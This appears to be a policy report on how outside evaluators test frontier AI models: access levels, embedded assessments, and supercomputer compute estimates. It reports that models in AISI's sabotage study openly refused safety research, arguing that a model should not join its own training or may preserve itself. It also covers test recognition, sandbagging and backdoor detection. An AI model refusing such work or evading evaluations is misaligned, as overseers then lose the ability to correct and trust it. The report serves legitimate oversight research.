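A developer can partly make up for limits on one kind of access by offering more of another. If it can spare only a few days for testing, it can share token probabilities, which give evaluators more precise results from the same number of queries. If it wants to keep its training methods secret, it can offer deeper access to the model instead. But an evaluator with only black-box access to the model would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, even after reading all of the training data.

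*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit can justify. It puts the best current practice at the lowest of four levels. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Holding the weights would help evaluators detect one simple form of deception, in which a developer gives them a safer model than the one it sells. An evaluator who still has the tested copy after the release can give it and the released model the same prompts and see whether their answers differ more than chance would explain.

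### Does deeper access find more?

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, where researchers can compare shallow and deep methods on the same model. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues (2025) in which attacks on a model's activations and weights uncovered harmful abilities that prompts alone had missed. This work supports their claim that red-teaming with access to internals gives more reliable results than black-box queries. Casper and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that white-box access gives evaluators many more methods.

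This result is to be expected because changing the prompt to search for harmful answers gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. A better prompt may exist. Fine-tuning tends to raise the estimate towards the true limit, but it can overshoot, since training may teach the model something it did not know. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using very few examples. In AISI's sandbagging study, a single correct example restored a model's full ability, and one example is unlikely to have taught it the whole subject.

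That study is weaker evidence that deep access helps evaluators detect deception. Even with fine-tuning, the testers did no better than tossing a coin for each model. Nobody knows how well these methods would work on a proprietary frontier model that had learned to hide its abilities during ordinary training.

Access to a company's records can also change an evaluator's conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the danger that AI will automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not have reached that view from a copy of the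 weights alone, because the speed of research inside a company depends on how its staff use the model. Even with this access, researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about how to weigh the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

### AISI's study of research sabotage

AISI's study of research sabotage shows how much an evaluator can learn from a proprietary model without seeing its internals. AI companies use their models to help with safety research. A model that objected to the aims of the research could deliberately do the work badly, which would make later models less safe. Souly and colleagues tested whether current models would do this.

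Each model was given a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used a testing tool called Petri to write messages from the assistant's colleagues and make up the results when the assistant ran a program or opened a file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach if the assistant refused or said it suspected a test.

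The researchers varied four features of the scenarios: the aim of the research, the task, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would change the model itself or another one. For example, a model might have to write training data that would make it less inclined to preserve itself. Each scenario gave the model opportunities to do the job badly.

A test like this fails if the model recognises it as a test and behaves well for that reason. Souly and colleagues therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company's servers, and copied the tools and instructions they found. They then showed the models pairs of transcripts, one from the simulation and one from real work by AISI staff, and asked which was the test. When the simulation covered ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, against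 50% for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often mentioned the unusually high stakes, which realistic detail cannot hide.

A grading model flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and concluded that all were false alarms, mostly poor choices that the model had reasonably explained. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. But Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused openly to do safety research. Their refusals included claims that a model should not take part in its own training, or that it is sometimes right for a model to preserve itself.

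Because Anthropic shared an unreleased model, AISI could look for problems that the company might still have been able to fix. AISI could also read the model's reasoning, which helped explain the refusals. The pre-release Opus sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might refuse, and then that it was overthinking the matter, which may be why it refused less often when it could reason first.

An evaluator who cannot read a model's reasoning may miss signs that the model suspects it is being tested. With reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. For GPT-5 the figure was zero. GPT-5 may have been less suspicious, but AISI could not see its reasoning, and the model wrote little other text while using tools. Souly and colleagues warn that this gave them less chance of noticing any suspicion.

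They also say their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of getting away with it, or only in response to a trigger the tests did not include. They tried a limited range of scenarios and looked at only one way a model could cause harm. Some of these gaps call for more scenarios rather than more access. Detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested does call for more access, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. With access to activations, an evaluator could train a probe to look for that recognition, then suppress the recognition and see whether the model behaved worse.

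AISI's whole study could run through a developer's interface, and probably did. If so, Anthropic's servers received AISI's scenario descriptions, because the researchers gave them to Sonnet 4.5 to act out. Three of the four models tested were also Anthropic's, and for those the company's servers processed both sides of the conversation. Anthropic may not have looked at any of it, but AISI would have had to take the company's word for that.

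### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 several developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks of AI agents working inside those companies. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning.

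Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders could examine the evidence instead. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies such as AISI.

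Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how the company designs its models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

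The first results suggest that redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is broader than the categories announced in October, though the assessment may have had its own terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the evidence it was unable to discuss, but readers cannot check its reasoning.

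OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

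*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, sets out detailed terms for a six-week project, starting in early December, to evaluate OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can query a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, read the models' full reasoning and run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the computers and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI turned down. It says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

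Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. A full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee, but not the public, would learn of anything alarming that Transluce found in an unreleased model.

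Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models secretly work against the company during training, testing and internal use. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

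METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It will look for misbehaviour the company's monitoring may have missed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Charnock and colleagues had found no outside test with that kind of access by January. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

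OpenAI's rules also provide for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles the company had set out for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing an attack before the weakness is fixed helps attackers. A delay is harder to defend when the finding concerns whether a company should release a model at all, because if it lasts beyond the release date, the public learns of the problem after the decision.

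### Four places to run the tests

An evaluator could query the model on the developer's servers, work inside the company, use an isolated part of a commercial cloud, or run a copy on a public supercomputer. The table's entries for the cloud and the supercomputer assume that the developer has agreed to put a copy of the weights there.

| Venue | Who runs the machine | What the evaluator can examine | Main drawbacks |
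|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, through an interface | Developer | Outputs, and any internals the interface provides | Developer can see the tests, limit queries and withdraw the model |
| Inside the developer | Developer | Unfinished models, internal tests, monitoring and staff, as agreed | Developer controls access and can redact findings |
| Commercial secure cloud | Cloud company, for whoever rents it | Everything about the model, if the contract allows it | Rental cost; the cloud company may have ties to the developer |
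| Public supercomputer | Laboratory, university or public agency | Everything about the model, if the agreement allows it | Slow to set up; developer's filters may be missing; state controls the machine |

A commercial cloud has practical advantages over a supercomputer. Developers already serve their models from such clouds, so their software needs less adaptation, and a cloud can keep a model available at all hours without a job queue. The NNSA tested Claude in a top-secret part of Amazon's cloud, which shows that a cloud can also meet strict security rules. An evaluator that rents the machines itself can keep the records of what happened on them, but it gains little over using the developer's own servers if the developer is the one renting. The cloud company's interests also matter, since Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic.

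If evaluators work inside a company, the weights might not have to be moved. Evaluators there can also see much that a copy of a model would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors its models properly and what it does when it finds a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar case for examining companies as a whole, since a model can cause harm without reaching the public. Embedding evaluators also avoids the risk of theft from sending valuable weights to another site.

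The main reply is that embedded evaluators still run their tests on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. The developer can promise in a contract not to look at the tests, but the evaluator has little way to check. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators and model owners need privacy from each other, and they explore cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides. If these methods worked at the scale of a frontier model, evaluators could keep their tests private on a machine they do not own, which would weaken the case for moving the weights.

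How much this matters depends on the test. For a study of a company's training and monitoring, embedding is clearly better, because most of the evidence never leaves the company. For a set of published questions, an ordinary interface is enough and there is little to hide. The reply is strongest for tests that lose their value once the developer has seen them, and for tests that the developer is not allowed to see. For example, the NNSA could not have typed classified questions about weapon designs into an ordinary Anthropic laptop.

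A public supercomputer can meet that need, and so can a government cloud. Using the supercomputer changes who holds the logs, but the state or the machine's operator could still read them. An evaluator who also wants privacy from the government would need rules restricting the government's access.

Transluce's staff will have six weeks at OpenAI. Evaluators allowed to keep a copy of a model on a machine outside the developer's control could retest it with methods developed since their first tests, even after the developer had retired it.

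## Sizing the computation and fitting it to the machine

A large public supercomputer can hold a frontier model and run most safety tests on it using only a small share of its chips. Getting the developer's software to work there is usually harder than finding enough computing power.

Developers rarely publish the size of their models, so an estimate has to start from an assumed size. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, and uses only 50 billion of them for any one token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few of them for each token.

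Isambard-AI can serve as the example machine. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes nodes with 384 gigabytes of fast memory across four chips, or 96 gigabytes per chip. The University of Bristol's higher figure, about 864 gigabytes per node, includes slower memory attached to the ordinary processors.

### Fitting the model into memory

The memory a model needs for its weights is:

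memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

The invented model therefore takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At 96 gigabytes per chip, it needs at least 11 chips. All the experts must stay in memory, even though most are idle at any moment, because the next token may need different ones. *FIRST*, the paper on the software that serves models at Argonne National Laboratory, reports about 16 gigabytes for models with 8 billion parameters, which fits the formula at two bytes per parameter.

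Eleven chips would leave almost no memory free after the weights. The model also needs memory for its key-value cache, the numbers it stores for each token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. If the invented model has 100 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, a token takes up 0.2 megabytes and a transcript of 100,000 tokens about 20 gigabytes. Sixteen chips, or four nodes, hold 1,536 gigabytes. That leaves 536 gigabytes after the weights, enough for about 26 such transcripts at once.

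A model with two-byte weights would need at least 21 chips, and one with 5 trillion one-byte parameters would need 53. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so memory for the weights is not a serious obstacle even if the real model is several times larger than the hypothetical one.

### Running a test campaign

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the arithmetic for running a model is roughly:

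operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

This comes to 100 billion operations per token for the invented model. A campaign of 1,000 agent tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 1 million tokens per attempt, uses 10 billion tokens and therefore 10^21 operations. That is a lot of text for a public laboratory. *FIRST* reports that Argonne's service generated just over 10 billion tokens for all 76 of its users in its first ten months.

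The time this takes depends on how fast the chips run in practice. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give a peak of about 4 petaflops per chip (4 × 10^15 operations a second) for 8-bit arithmetic, but that assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that language models rarely use. Without it, the peak is about half that. A model generating text runs far below even the lower peak, because the chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. At 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, or 5% of the lower peak, the campaign needs 10^7 chip-seconds, or about 2,800 GPU-hours. Sixteen chips would finish in just over a week, and 160 chips running ten copies of the model would finish in 17 hours.

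The whole of Isambard-AI provides about 3.9 million GPU-hours in 30 days (5,448 × 24 × 30). The campaign would use 0.07% of that.

The speed is the least certain of these assumptions, especially for agents, which build up long transcripts. Each chip can read about 4 terabytes a second from its fast memory, so reading all 96 gigabytes takes about a fortieth of a second. In that time, every transcript in progress gains one token. If the transcripts average 10,000 tokens, 16 chips can work on about 260 at once and produce about 10,000 tokens a second, not far below the 16,000 assumed above. If they average 100,000 tokens, only 26 fit, the rate falls to about 1,000 a second, and the campaign takes about 43,000 GPU-hours. Spreading each copy of the model over 32 chips would roughly halve the GPU-hours, because all the extra memory could go to transcripts.

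The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. And it assumes that the software keeps the cache while the model waits for a tool to respond. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and the software discards the cache each time, the model has to reread everything so far at every call, and processes about 50 times as many tokens in total. (Reading is much faster than writing, so the time would grow by less than that.)

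The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | GPU-hours | Share of Isambard-AI for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 0.07% |
| 200 billion active parameters instead of 50 billion | 11,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 attempts per task instead of 10 | 28,000 | 0.7% |
| Transcripts averaging 100,000 tokens | 43,000 | 1.1% |
| 1 billion tokens per attempt instead of 1 million | 2.8 million | 71% |

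Only the last change makes the campaign too large for a shared machine. It is also the hardest to rule out, because models can solve harder problems with more tokens, so an evaluator who allows too few may underestimate a model.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the model. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that steady the training. The hypothetical model would therefore need 16 terabytes, which requires at least 167 chips. The true number would be higher, because training also has to hold activations in memory while it calculates the gradients.

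Training requires little computation by comparison. It takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as running the model. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 83 GPU-hours, or half an hour on 168 chips. The evaluator needs a large block of the machine for a short time, which supercomputers are good at providing but which would be awkward to rent.

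A method that needs less memory leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones added to each layer. Training a billion new weights would take 16 gigabytes on top of the 1,000 gigabytes the model already needs, so the job fits on the 16 chips that run the model. This is enough for many tests of hidden ability, but an evaluator who wants to know the most that retraining could achieve would also want to try training all the weights.

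Retraining the model from the beginning, for example to learn whether leaving certain virology papers out of the training data would have prevented a dangerous ability, is not feasible. With 20 trillion tokens of training data, it would take 6 × 10^24 operations. Training uses chips more efficiently than generating text does, but even at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, it would occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than a month. Researchers can run such experiments on much smaller models, though the results may not carry over to large ones.

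### Recording activations

For interpretability research, storage can matter more than arithmetic. The space that saved activations take up is:

storage = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

The width is how many numbers each layer passes on for each token. With a width of 16,384 and two bytes per number, the activations for 1 billion tokens fill about 33 terabytes per layer. All 100 layers would fill 3.3 petabytes, about an eighth of Isambard-AI's shared storage.

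Few studies need to save that much. A researcher who trains a probe on 10,000 true and false statements might keep one layer's activations for the last token of each statement. Those activations take up about 0.3 gigabytes.

Researchers need the larger quantities to train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into features people may be able to interpret. For the invented model, an autoencoder with a million features would have about 33 billion weights. Training it on 1 billion tokens from one layer would take about 550 GPU-hours, and training one for each of the 100 layers would take about 55,000. Copying the activations to another site over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take more than seven hours for one layer's 33 terabytes and about a month for the full 3.3 petabytes.

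The next table compares these tests and two smaller ones. The question set has 400 questions, with 10 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt. Each automated jailbreak search tries 500 variants of a 200-token text at each of 500 steps.

| Test of the invented model | Chips needed at once | GPU-hours | Cheap on Isambard-AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 16 | 6 | Yes |
| Agent campaign | 16 or more | 2,800 to 43,000 | Yes, unless attempts are extremely long |
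| 1,000 automated jailbreak searches | 16 or more | 14,000 | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | At least 167 | 83 | Yes, but needs many chips together |
| Probe on 10,000 statements | 16 | Under 1 | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders for all 100 layers | 16 or more | 55,000 | Moderately, and storage is a burden |
| Training again from the beginning | Thousands | 4 million or more | No |

These figures cover the arithmetic alone. Loading the model, fixing errors and repeating failed runs could easily double or triple the smaller ones.

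### Models built for other chips

A model's weights are numbers that a developer can copy to any machine, but the programs that multiply them are less portable. For speed, engineers write small routines called kernels to suit one kind of chip, including its memory and its way of handling numbers. Google runs its models mainly on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips. Most public supercomputers have neither. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use Nvidia chips, Frontier and El Capitan use AMD's, and Aurora uses Intel's. Britain's second AI machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel chips.

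Free software for running open-weight models already supports some of these chips. Argonne's system uses two such programs, vLLM and Infinity, which *FIRST* describes as optimised for two generations of Nvidia chip and for AMD's MI250. It doesn't list Intel's chips, even though Argonne's flagship machine, Aurora, uses them.

A developer that already uses several kinds of chip has less work to do to adapt a model to a public supercomputer. In its list of large data centres, the research group Epoch AI gives Anthropic as a user of both an Amazon site in Indiana and SpaceX's Colossus 1, which runs on Nvidia chips. Anthropic has therefore probably adapted at least some of its models to Nvidia chips and could move one to Isambard-AI, which also uses them, more easily than to Aurora. OpenAI put its o3 model on Venado, another Nvidia machine.

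Even two Nvidia machines can differ in their ordinary processors and in the number formats they support. The ordinary processors in Isambard-AI are Arm designs, as McIntosh-Smith and colleagues explain, whereas most data-centre software is built for the x86 processors of Intel and AMD. A developer would have to rebuild its programs before they would run. Nvidia's newest chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Isambard-AI's cannot. A developer whose model uses 4-bit weights would have to store them in a larger format there, which could double the memory needed.

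Moving a model to different chips can also change its behaviour slightly. Different chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the model occasionally picks a different token, which affects the rest of the answer. Because the answers may differ, it would be better to give both versions the same few thousand texts and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. Small, scattered differences are harmless, but large ones could mean that the move damaged the model, and an evaluator who missed this might report that a dangerous model was safe.

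All of this takes time, which evaluators rarely have before a release. A developer and a laboratory could do most of the work in advance on an older model from the same family, then swap in the new weights if the design has not changed much.

### The developer's private software

Frontier developers write much of their own software for running models, which splits the weights among chips, manages the cache, formats conversations and connects the model to tools. *FIRST* calls adding a model to Argonne's service "straightforward", but only if one of the service's programs supports the model. Volunteers or the developer usually write that support for an open-weight model, but nobody outside the company can write it for a model whose design is secret.

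The developer could write the support and share it with the evaluator. This gives the evaluator the most freedom, but it reveals the model's design, which some developers guard almost as closely as the weights. The developer could instead deliver its own software in a sealed package that accepts and returns text. That keeps the design secret and makes the model behave as it does in the real product, but the evaluator again has only black-box access, even though the model has moved. A compromise would be a sealed package that also lets the evaluator read activations, change them and fine-tune the model in agreed ways.

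Fast software also makes interpretability research harder. Kernel fusion, a common technique, combines several steps of the calculation into one so that the chip never writes the intermediate results to its main memory. Those results may be the activations a researcher wants. Researchers can recover them by turning fusion off or by running the model in plain PyTorch, the standard research software, but the model then runs more slowly. *FIRST* puts Nvidia's fastest serving software, which uses fusion among other methods, at roughly four times the output of plain PyTorch. With a fourfold slowdown, the basic agent campaign would need about 11,000 GPU-hours, which Isambard-AI could still provide.

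### Queues, continuous service and Argonne's answer

A supercomputer's job queue suits tests that can start at any hour. An evaluator can put 4,000 questions in a file, submit a job that loads the model and answers them all, and collect the results the next day. Agent campaigns can work the same way if the practice networks run inside the same job and the software saves its progress before the job's time runs out.

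A model has to stay available throughout a test if people are attacking it by hand or if an agent's tools run on another computer. For these tests, the operator can reserve nodes for a fixed period, as McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned for Isambard-AI. Keeping 16 chips available day and night for 20 business days would use about 10,800 GPU-hours, most of which would go unused if a few dozen specialists were the only users. The whole reservation would still take less than 0.3% of the machine's monthly capacity.

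Argonne has built a more flexible solution, an inference service that began in July 2024 and launched publicly in May 2026. It runs on the *FIRST* software, whose gateway checks each researcher's identity and passes the request to a machine that has the model loaded. Woodie (2026), in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, reported that the service offered about 35 models, with about 10 loaded at any time.

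The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs an inference service on Sophia, a cluster of Nvidia chips. According to its user guide, five of the service's ten nodes keep popular models loaded. The other five rotate among the remaining models, unloading each after two hours without a request. The first question to an unloaded model can take 10 to 15 minutes, or longer if the nodes are busy. Users with many questions can submit up to 150,000 in one file. One such batch in the guide's sample results processed about 109 million tokens at 3,900 a second. At that rate, the invented campaign's 10 billion tokens would take about a month, and the guide's sample request is for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

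Argonne National Laboratory's AI research service doesn't seem to use Aurora, although Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reported that it does. The laboratory's announcement names dedicated systems, including Sophia and a smaller cluster called Metis, and ALCF's annual report describes these as working "alongside" Aurora. The hardware list in Salim (2026), *ALCF Inference Service*, a set of training slides from August, doesn't include Aurora either. Argonne reserved separate, much smaller machines for the service, so it has not shown that a giant machine with a job queue can also run a continuous service.

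The service shows that a public laboratory can run many models for many people, and that this helps with testing. In one evaluation of 15 models, with more than 50,000 requests, researchers needed about 40% less time than if they had set up each model by hand, according to ALCF's annual report. But the service's catalogue consists of open-weight models and Argonne's own. According to the user guide, anyone who wants a private model deployment can contact the support staff, so an evaluator with a developer's weights would naturally start there.

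Two features would need attention first. Salim warns that the service still needs better streaming (sending the answer as the model writes it) to keep long agent runs from timing out. Requests to Sophia also pass through Globus Compute, which runs in Amazon's cloud, so confidential test questions would leave the laboratory on their way to the model. Minerva, a newer cluster, has a direct connection that avoids this. Each of its eight nodes has 1,440 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the invented model.

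Salim also lists a larger machine, Tara, which has 2,688 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, but the slides describe working connections only for the other three clusters. If Argonne brings Tara fully into the service, evaluators could run several copies of a frontier-sized model on it at once.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has gone further in combining the two ways of working. Its new supercomputer, Lux, opened to users in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux has both a conventional job queue and Kubernetes, the software cloud companies use to keep programs running continuously. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge, says some nodes may be reserved for persistent services. Each of Lux's AMD chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as each of Isambard-AI's, so four chips could hold the invented model's weights and 56 could hold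 everything needed for full fine-tuning. On paper, Lux is the best fit among the public machines, provided the developer's software runs on AMD chips.

### Public and private capacity

Private companies have far more computing power than any public laboratory. Epoch AI compares sites in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Isambard-AI, which uses this type of chip, has about 5,400. Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million from July 2026, about 200 times as many. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024.

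The gap in electricity is about as wide. Isambard-AI draws less than 5 megawatts, and Amazon's site in Indiana can draw about 1,037, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The US plans much larger public machines. In October 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced nine, which Zhang (2025) describes in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*. The two biggest for AI, Equinox and Solstice, would be at Argonne. According to the DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, delivered in 2026, and Solstice would have 100,000. The table's estimates for both assume that each Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the ratio that Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies for a recent version of the chip.

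| Machine | Chips | H100 equivalents, roughly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tara, Argonne | 2,688 Nvidia | 2,700 | On the inference service's hardware list, August 2026 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia | 5,400 | Running |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD | 10,000 | Running since November 2026 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia | 25,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | 250,000 | Planned, no date given |
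| Stargate Abilene, used by OpenAI | Not compared | 764,000 | Epoch AI's estimate, October 2026 |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX | Not compared | 1.1 million | Epoch AI's projection from July 2026 |

The planned dates are uncertain. Oak Ridge had hoped to have Lux working in early 2026. Zhang reported that Los Alamos planned to have both of its new machines, Mission and Vision, running in 2027, but the NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Only a first server, for testing, was due at the laboratory in the summer of 2026. The plans for Solstice are the vaguest, and Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, finds it unclear who is paying for it, where it will be located and what research it is for. AMD helped pay for Lux, so some of these "public" machines are partly private ventures.

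For most tests the gap doesn't matter, because an evaluator needs capacity for only one model and a few hundred transcripts, while a developer needs to train new models and serve millions of customers. The gap matters most when a model becomes dangerous only after using a very large number of tokens on a task. A developer with Colossus 2 could run the campaign with 1 billion tokens per attempt in about two and a half hours. Isambard-AI would need three weeks of exclusive use, so outside evaluators there would have to run a few tasks at that length and estimate the results for the rest.

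## Obtaining the model: agreements, orders and proposed laws

Testers need a frontier model's weights to run it on a public supercomputer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a proprietary model has to choose to share them, because no US or British law written for AI requires developers to give weights to a government laboratory.

Developers share models with government testers in both countries, under agreements whose terms are mostly secret. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. A US Senate bill would let the Department of Energy (DOE) demand the weights themselves, but it has not become law.

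### Agreements with CAISI

In May 2026 CAISI, the US centre that tests frontier models, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI has tested some leading models that were still unreleased in May. Experts from other agencies can take part, so a weapons scientist at a DOE laboratory, for example, could help test a model even if the laboratory had no agreement with the developer.

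A developer can decline to sign, and the announcement mentions no penalty for one that signs and later withholds a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements promised NIST access to major new models but did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests. They also left out some frontier developers. The May agreements added some of those developers, though Meta was not among the companies named.

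NIST has not said whether developers give CAISI any model weights. Its statement that developers "provide" models could mean that they deliver a copy or give CAISI a login. The reduced safeguards do not show which, because a developer can run a special version on its own servers and let only CAISI's staff query it.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which have no connection to the developer's ordinary servers, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside them. But that copy could be in a commercial cloud, as it was when the NNSA tested Claude in a top-secret part of Amazon's cloud. There is no published evidence that CAISI has ever put a proprietary model on a public supercomputer.

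The only agreement known to have done that is OpenAI's with Los Alamos, which the laboratory made to use the model. An agreement for testing would need more terms. The evaluators would want permission to fine-tune the model and record its activations, a promise that the developer would not see their prompts, and the right to publish. The developer would want to know who could log in and when the laboratory would delete its copy.

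### AISI's access

The UK's AISI also relies on agreements, because it has no legal power to demand a model. The government could still press a reluctant company in other ways, for instance when deciding which AI products to buy.

In practice, leading developers have cooperated. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company worked with AISI, the US government and several private organisations in the weeks before it launched Fable 5. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

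Anthropic would have had little reason to send the weights to Britain for that work, because a copy of the weights does not include all the safeguards. AISI's priority access to Isambard-AI would be more useful for fine-tuning a model or studying its activations, but AISI would have to persuade its developer to allow either.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system for reviewing such models before release. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out how it should work:

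1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
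4. The government and the developer choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of important systems such as power grids.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public release may be even later. They include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, and several agencies may have to share it.

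The order refers to "access" and never mentions weights. It requires rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider theft. Such rules would suit either a copy on a government computer or a login to the developer's servers. The order also states that this part of it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The DOE owns the country's largest public supercomputers, but it has no named role in the order. It could take part only as one of the "other agencies" that the lead departments may bring in. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directs several officials, including the secretary of energy, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. That work could include joint testing, which gives the DOE some basis for offering its machines,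 but the memorandum does not oblige a developer to accept.

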